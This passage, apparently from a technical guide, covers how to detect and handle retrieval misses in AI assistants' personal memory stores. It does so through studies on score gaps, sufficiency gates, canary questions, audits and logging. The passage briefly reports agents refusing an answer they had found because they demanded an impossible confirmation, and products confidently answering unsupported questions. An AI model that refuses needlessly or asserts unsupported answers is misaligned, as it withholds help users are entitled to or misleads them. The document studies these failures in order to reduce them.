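For the allergy question at k = 3, the gap is 0.58 − 0.47 = 0.11. If the third-best match for the flight question scores 0.20, its gap is 0.32, so the gap correctly marks the flight as the safer answer. On BRIGHT, the gap's AUROC was 0.61 to 0.65. Holdcroft and colleagues also had Qwen3.6-27B answer 1,384 BRIGHT questions from the top 5 documents, and GPT-4o graded the answers. They then calculated what the accuracy would have been if the system had answered only the questions it was most confident about.

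| Share of questions answered | Accuracy, chosen by best score | Accuracy, chosen by gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.8% | 74.1% |
| 25% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| 50% | 64.5% | 68.8% |
| All | 63.5% | 63.5% |

Even among the most trusted tenth of answers, a quarter were wrong. In a personal store the gap can also mislead, because a single competing memory, such as the one about the nephew, may score well above everything else. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) reports that failures were harder to predict with dense retrieval alone than when a language model also judged the results.

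A fixed cut-off also has to be reset whenever the embedder changes. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), a cut-off of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of text pairs with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 84.5% with gte-base. Fitting a correction curve for each embedder made the same cut-off mean nearly the same thing for all six embedders tested. But the curve rescales the scores without changing their order, so the hay-fever memory would still rank ahead of the flight.

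### Distances in the store and stated confidence

A classifier that uses many distances might do better than a single score. Zhechev, Ralev and colleagues at the database company Redis built one in *The Geometry of Agent Memory* (2026). Its 25 features include the distance from the question to the nearest memory, the average distance to the nearest five, the number of memories in the store and how closely the memories match the original conversation. They trained it on 2,367 graded answers to 500 LongMemEval questions. Five memory systems produced the answers in March and April 2026, with GPT-4o as the answer model. The vectors came from text-embedding-3-small.

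| Information given to the classifier | AUROC for a right answer |
|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest memory | 0.603 |
| All 25 features | 0.640 |
| Difficulty of the question (type, length and topic) | 0.655 |
| Difficulty, and which memory system answered | 0.679 |
| Difficulty, memory system and all 25 features | 0.681 |

The distances did slightly worse than a guess based on the question alone. When the classifier already had the difficulty and the system as inputs, the distances added 0.002, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.014, so the study does not show a gain.

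On questions about things the assistant had said, the AUROC rose to 0.841, but predicting errors only from which system had answered gave an AUROC of 0.826, mainly because one system made 41 of the 73 errors. For preference questions, the nearest memory was on average slightly closer when the answer was wrong than when it was right. When Zhechev and colleagues trained the classifier on four systems and tested it on the fifth, its AUROC averaged 0.603, and for one system it was 0.467.

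The study predicts wrong answers of every kind, without checking which ones came from a retrieval miss. The distances might predict misses better than they predict errors in general, but testing that would require the store and prompt checks described earlier.

Distance is still the right way to choose memories. Zhechev and colleagues gave the answer model different sets of 15 memories from the same store.

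| Memories in the prompt | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 15 | 75.2% | 79.0% |
| Random 15 | 11.4% | 9.1% |
| Farthest 15 | 6.8% | 6.0% |

Near memories are far more useful than random ones, but a search returns near memories even when it misses its target. Distance separates good candidates from bad ones within a store, but it is a poor guide to whether the best candidates are good enough.

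The answer model's own confidence was worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Zhechev and colleagues asked the model how sure it was in three of the systems, and the AUROC was about 0.43, meaning that in about 57% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer had the higher confidence.

Another common check is to ask the same question several times and look for disagreement. It is weak here because every attempt starts from nearly the same memories. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) found that wrong answers varied less when the retrieved texts overlapped more between attempts. If the cashew sentence is missing from all five prompts, the model will probably answer "no food allergies" all five times.

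### Checking whether the evidence is enough

Another approach is a sufficiency gate, a model that runs before the answer model and judges whether the retrieved text contains what the question needs. Answer models could do this themselves, but not all of them do. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 open models, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of such questions. Newer reasoning models do better, and *IRB* (2026) found that they often recognize irrelevant text and decline to answer.

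The gate that Chen and colleagues built, RINSE, adds up three scores:

- how well the passages cover each part of the question
- whether any passage contains something that looks like an answer
- whether the internal state of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, after reading the passages together, resembles its state on sufficient evidence

A September 2026 test of RINSE used pairs of cases, one with sufficient evidence and one without. Averaged over six datasets, RINSE scored the sufficient case higher in 83.7% of pairs. GPT-6 Luna, asked directly whether the evidence was enough, did so in 78.4%, with ties counted as half. RINSE takes about 36 milliseconds per question.

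The average hides the results on SQuAD 2.0, the dataset closest to the problem of competing memories. Its insufficient cases pair a passage with a question on the same subject that the passage does not answer, much as the nephew memory is about a food allergy but not the user's. On this dataset, RINSE was right in 68.4% of pairs and GPT-6 Luna in 79.9%. A larger model may therefore be the better gate for a memory system, even though it is slower and costs more.

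Chen and colleagues then put RINSE in front of the 12 models. The share of insufficient cases that the models answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, so the gate stopped only about one in five of the unsupported answers. It also stopped some good answers, as the share of sufficient cases the models answered fell from 86.1% to 78.3%.

Whether that trade pays depends on how often the evidence is insufficient and how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal. Let m be the share of questions for which the search missed something needed, and let w be the harm of one wrong answer, measured in right answers lost. Suppose, to keep the sum simple, that every answer from sufficient evidence is right and every other answer is wrong. The gate pays when

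w × 0.125 × m > 0.078 × (1 − m)

The 0.125 and 0.078 are the two falls in the answer rate.

| Miss rate | Wrong answers prevented per 1,000 questions | Right answers withheld per 1,000 | Gate pays if a wrong answer is worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 74 | 12 right answers lost |
| 10% | 13 | 70 | 5.6 right answers lost |
| 20% | 25 | 62 | 2.5 right answers lost |
| 40% | 50 | 47 | 0.9 right answers lost |

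At a miss rate of 20%, the gate is worth having for allergies and medicines but probably not for film recommendations. Improving the search makes the gate harder to justify, because fewer of the answers it withholds would have been bad.

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single question. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, give a right answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −w. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the general name for answering from retrieved text.) If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − w(1 − p), which is positive only when

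p > w / (w + 1)

With w = 4, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. With w = 20, which might suit a question about an allergy, it should be at least 95% sure. The weakness of this rule is that none of the signals above gives a trustworthy estimate of p.

These calculations assume that the gate can only refuse. If it searches again instead, a false alarm adds a few seconds and no answer is lost. Judging from the drop in answer rates, the gate would trigger roughly 110 extra searches per 1,000 questions at a miss rate of 20%, few enough that a team could make it much stricter.

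Using a gate to end a search early is less promising. Another paper, *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency*, compared a fixed search budget with a version that chose its next searches and when to stop based on what it had found. The fixed budget reached some of the marked evidence for 73.5% of questions, and the adaptive version did so for 73.0%. The paper concludes that estimates of sufficiency made without knowing the right answer are too unreliable to use for deciding when to stop searching.

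### What to do when a check fails

A system should not rely on a weak signal alone to protect users from dangerous mistakes. Any one of three events can start the steps listed below: a failed check, a draft reply that says there is no record, or a question on a fixed set of topics, such as allergies, medicines or payments. For those topics, the system should start the steps even if every signal looks healthy.

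1. **Search again by another method.** Repeating the same search returns the same memories, so the second one should be lexical if the first was dense, or use a rewritten question.
2. **Scan more of the store.** The system can go deeper into the ranking, or have a language model read everything.
3. **Ask the user.** The user is often the only one who knows.
4. **Abstain**, in words that leave open the possibility of a miss.

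Good evidence supports scanning further. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency*, answers based on ten conversation turns were right for 53.5% of 200 LoCoMo questions. Fetching the next eight turns from the text ranking raised this to 67.5%, and two more fetches raised it only to 70.0%. The test ran in autumn 2026, with GPT-5.5 marking the answers. Since most of the gain came from the first extra fetch, a fixed limit of one or two extra fetches is a sensible default.

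For a topic on the fixed list, a full read of the store is worth the 100,000 or so tokens it takes. *MemAudit* (2026) compared a system's normal search with a dump of its whole store and found that the dump held recoverable evidence that the top-k search could not reach. The reading model should be told to list every memory that could change the answer, not to answer the question. It can then include the cashew sentence, which does not look like an answer. If a full read turns up nothing, a retrieval miss is unlikely, and the fact was probably lost at storage or never mentioned by the user.

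The system asks the user only after the scans, because people dislike repeating themselves. The question should be specific, such as "Is there anything you can't eat?" before an order goes to a caterer. A reply such as "Yes, cashews, I told you" corrects the order and gives the system a plainly worded memory that later searches will find more easily. If nobody is available to reply, as when an agent works overnight, the agent should leave the form unsent, or enter "unknown" if the form allows it.

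### What to say when nothing turns up

An honest abstention describes what the system did, and makes no claim about what the user said.

| What the system has done | A reply that is accurate |
|---|---|
| One search | "I couldn't find a food allergy in my notes, but I may have missed it. Do you have any?" |
| A read of the whole store | "None of my notes mentions a food allergy of yours. I don't keep a note of everything, so please tell me if you have one." |

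The answer "You never mentioned a food allergy" is unsafe in both cases, because the system may have dropped the remark when it stored the conversation. Only a search of the complete original conversation could support that answer.

Users cannot easily correct a false denial. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice assistant for personal memories, points out that people can check a fact about the world elsewhere but have no outside source for what was said in their own kitchen. Many of the assistant's users rely on it because their memory is failing, and the paper argues that for them a fluent but invented answer amounts to a corrupted memory.

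The careful wording loses no marks on at least one benchmark. Under LongMemEval's marking instructions, which Goel and colleagues reproduce, a reply to an unanswerable question counts as correct if it says that the information is incomplete, or that the system has related information but not what the user asked for.

Some researchers train the answer model itself to distinguish supported answers from guesses. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. When the evidence is sufficient, the trained model quotes it and answers. Otherwise it may give its best guess, with a warning that the retrieved text does not support it. That suits questions about history, which the model can often answer from general knowledge. It works less well for a question about the user's own allergies, because the model has no basis for a guess and the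 user can easily overlook the warning. Chen and colleagues add that such training has to be repeated for each new model.

### Planted questions

Live checks don't show how many bad answers still get through. One way to find out is to ask questions whose answers the store is known to lack, which Do Rosario and colleagues call knowledge-gap canaries. In August 2026 they gave three commercial products the same 1,000 documents and 1,000 factual questions. They kept as canaries the 18 questions whose collected document turned out not to contain the answer. They asked each product every canary three times and counted any answer as a violation, even a correct one.

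| Product | Answer model | Canaries answered | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7% | 97.5% |
| OpenAI's file search | GPT-5.4 | 22.2% | 98.0% |
| Google's File Search | Gemini 3 Flash | 98.1% | 97.0% |

All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells the product with the lowest violation rate. They disclosed this, released their logs, and ranked OpenAI's product first on their overall score. The comparison also favoured the two rival products in one respect, because only they had an instruction to decline. With 18 questions, the gap between 16.7% and 22.2% is a single canary, too small to show a difference between those products, but 98.1% is too far from both to be chance.

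The accuracy column shows that the three products are about equally accurate when they answer. Only the planted canary questions show that Google's product almost never declines. It answered 53 of them and got 33 right, so ordinary marking would have counted most of those answers as correct.

Canaries work even better for personal memory because the model can't answer them from general knowledge. A team can make them by copying a store and deleting the memories that hold the answers, which gives the answer model the same prompt as a miss would. The share of canaries it answers therefore estimates the "share of misses answered" in the earlier formula for wrong answers. Long and colleagues' benchmark includes similar questions about facts the simulated users never mentioned.

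The team also needs questions that do have answers in the store, since a system that refuses everything would have a perfect canary score.

### Auditing a sample of real questions

Canaries measure what happens after a miss. An audit estimates how often misses happen in real use, without a list of right answers. Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Re:CAP*, designed one at JPMorgan Chase for document search. It works as follows:

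1. A language model lists the topics that the answer and the retrieved documents cover.
2. It writes five new questions about relevant topics that are not on the list. Each must include a name, number or date from the original question or answer.
3. The system's own search runs on each question and returns up to 50 documents.
4. A language model judges whether each document adds a new topic, repeats an old one or is irrelevant.
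5. The loop repeats, up to three rounds, until nothing new appears.

The tests used GPT-5.2 for the answers, GPT-4.1 for most of the other steps, and BM25 combined with a small MiniLM embedder for retrieval. On MuSiQue, 29.4% of the correct documents that Re:CAP found were outside the top 500 of a BM25 search on the original question. Three people reviewed 123 documents that BM25, dense and hybrid searches had all left out of their top 500, and judged that 78.9% added something the original answer lacked.

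Each audit takes 250 to 500 model calls and cost $0.59 to $2.05 per question on the benchmarks, so Joshi and colleagues run it on samples, for example before and after changing the embedder. It works poorly as an alarm for single answers because, on two live systems, it found an uncovered topic for nearly every question.

Because Re:CAP searches with the system's own retriever, it can find a document only if that document ranks high for one of its new questions. In the tests with few correct documents per question, about 95% of the documents it missed never appeared in any search. The rule about names probably also makes it worse at finding reworded memories. A probe about the cashew remark would have to use a term from the answer, such as "hay fever," which would steer the search away from the remark.

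A personal store is simpler to audit because it is small enough to read in full. On one of the live systems, Re:CAP used an average of 1.18 million input tokens per question, more than ten times the length of a 5,000-memory store. A team could sample 200 real questions a month, have a strong model read the whole store and list every memory relevant to each one, and compare the lists with the saved prompts. A person should check some of the apparent misses, because a model reading 5,000 memories will sometimes list irrelevant ones. None of the studies here tested this design.

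### What to log for each answer

When a user complains, the team needs enough information to run the three checks from the section on diagnosis. For each answer, the system should save:

- the question as typed, and every query it actually searched with
- the ID, rank and similarity of each memory returned, for each search method
- the memories that a cut-off, reranker or length limit removed
- the exact text sent to the answer model, and the reply
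- the versions of the embedder, index and answer model, and a way to reconstruct the store as it was at that moment
- the warning signals, their thresholds and the fallback steps taken
- whether the system answered, asked or abstained, and anything it stored afterwards
- a link to any later correction from the user

Each stored memory should also point to the conversation it came from, as every record does in REMORA.

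Separate fields should record whether the system found the evidence and whether its answer was right. *HoMe* (2026), a November study of tuning memory systems, describes an agent that read the right note but still declined to answer because it required confirmation that the task was finished. The memory would never contain that confirmation, so more searching would not have helped. In early trials of their own product, Do Rosario and colleagues found the same fault in about a third of failures, where the retrieved text contained the answer.

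A field that records only whether sources were attached is almost useless for catching wrong answers. Excluding the canaries, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources, and all of the wrong answers from Google's product came with retrieved text.

Corrections such as "I told you I can't eat cashews!" are the most valuable log entries, because only they give a live system the right answer. They undercount misses, since users who don't notice an error won't complain. The logs hold everything the user has told the assistant, so they need the same access limits as the store, and a request to forget something must apply to them too.
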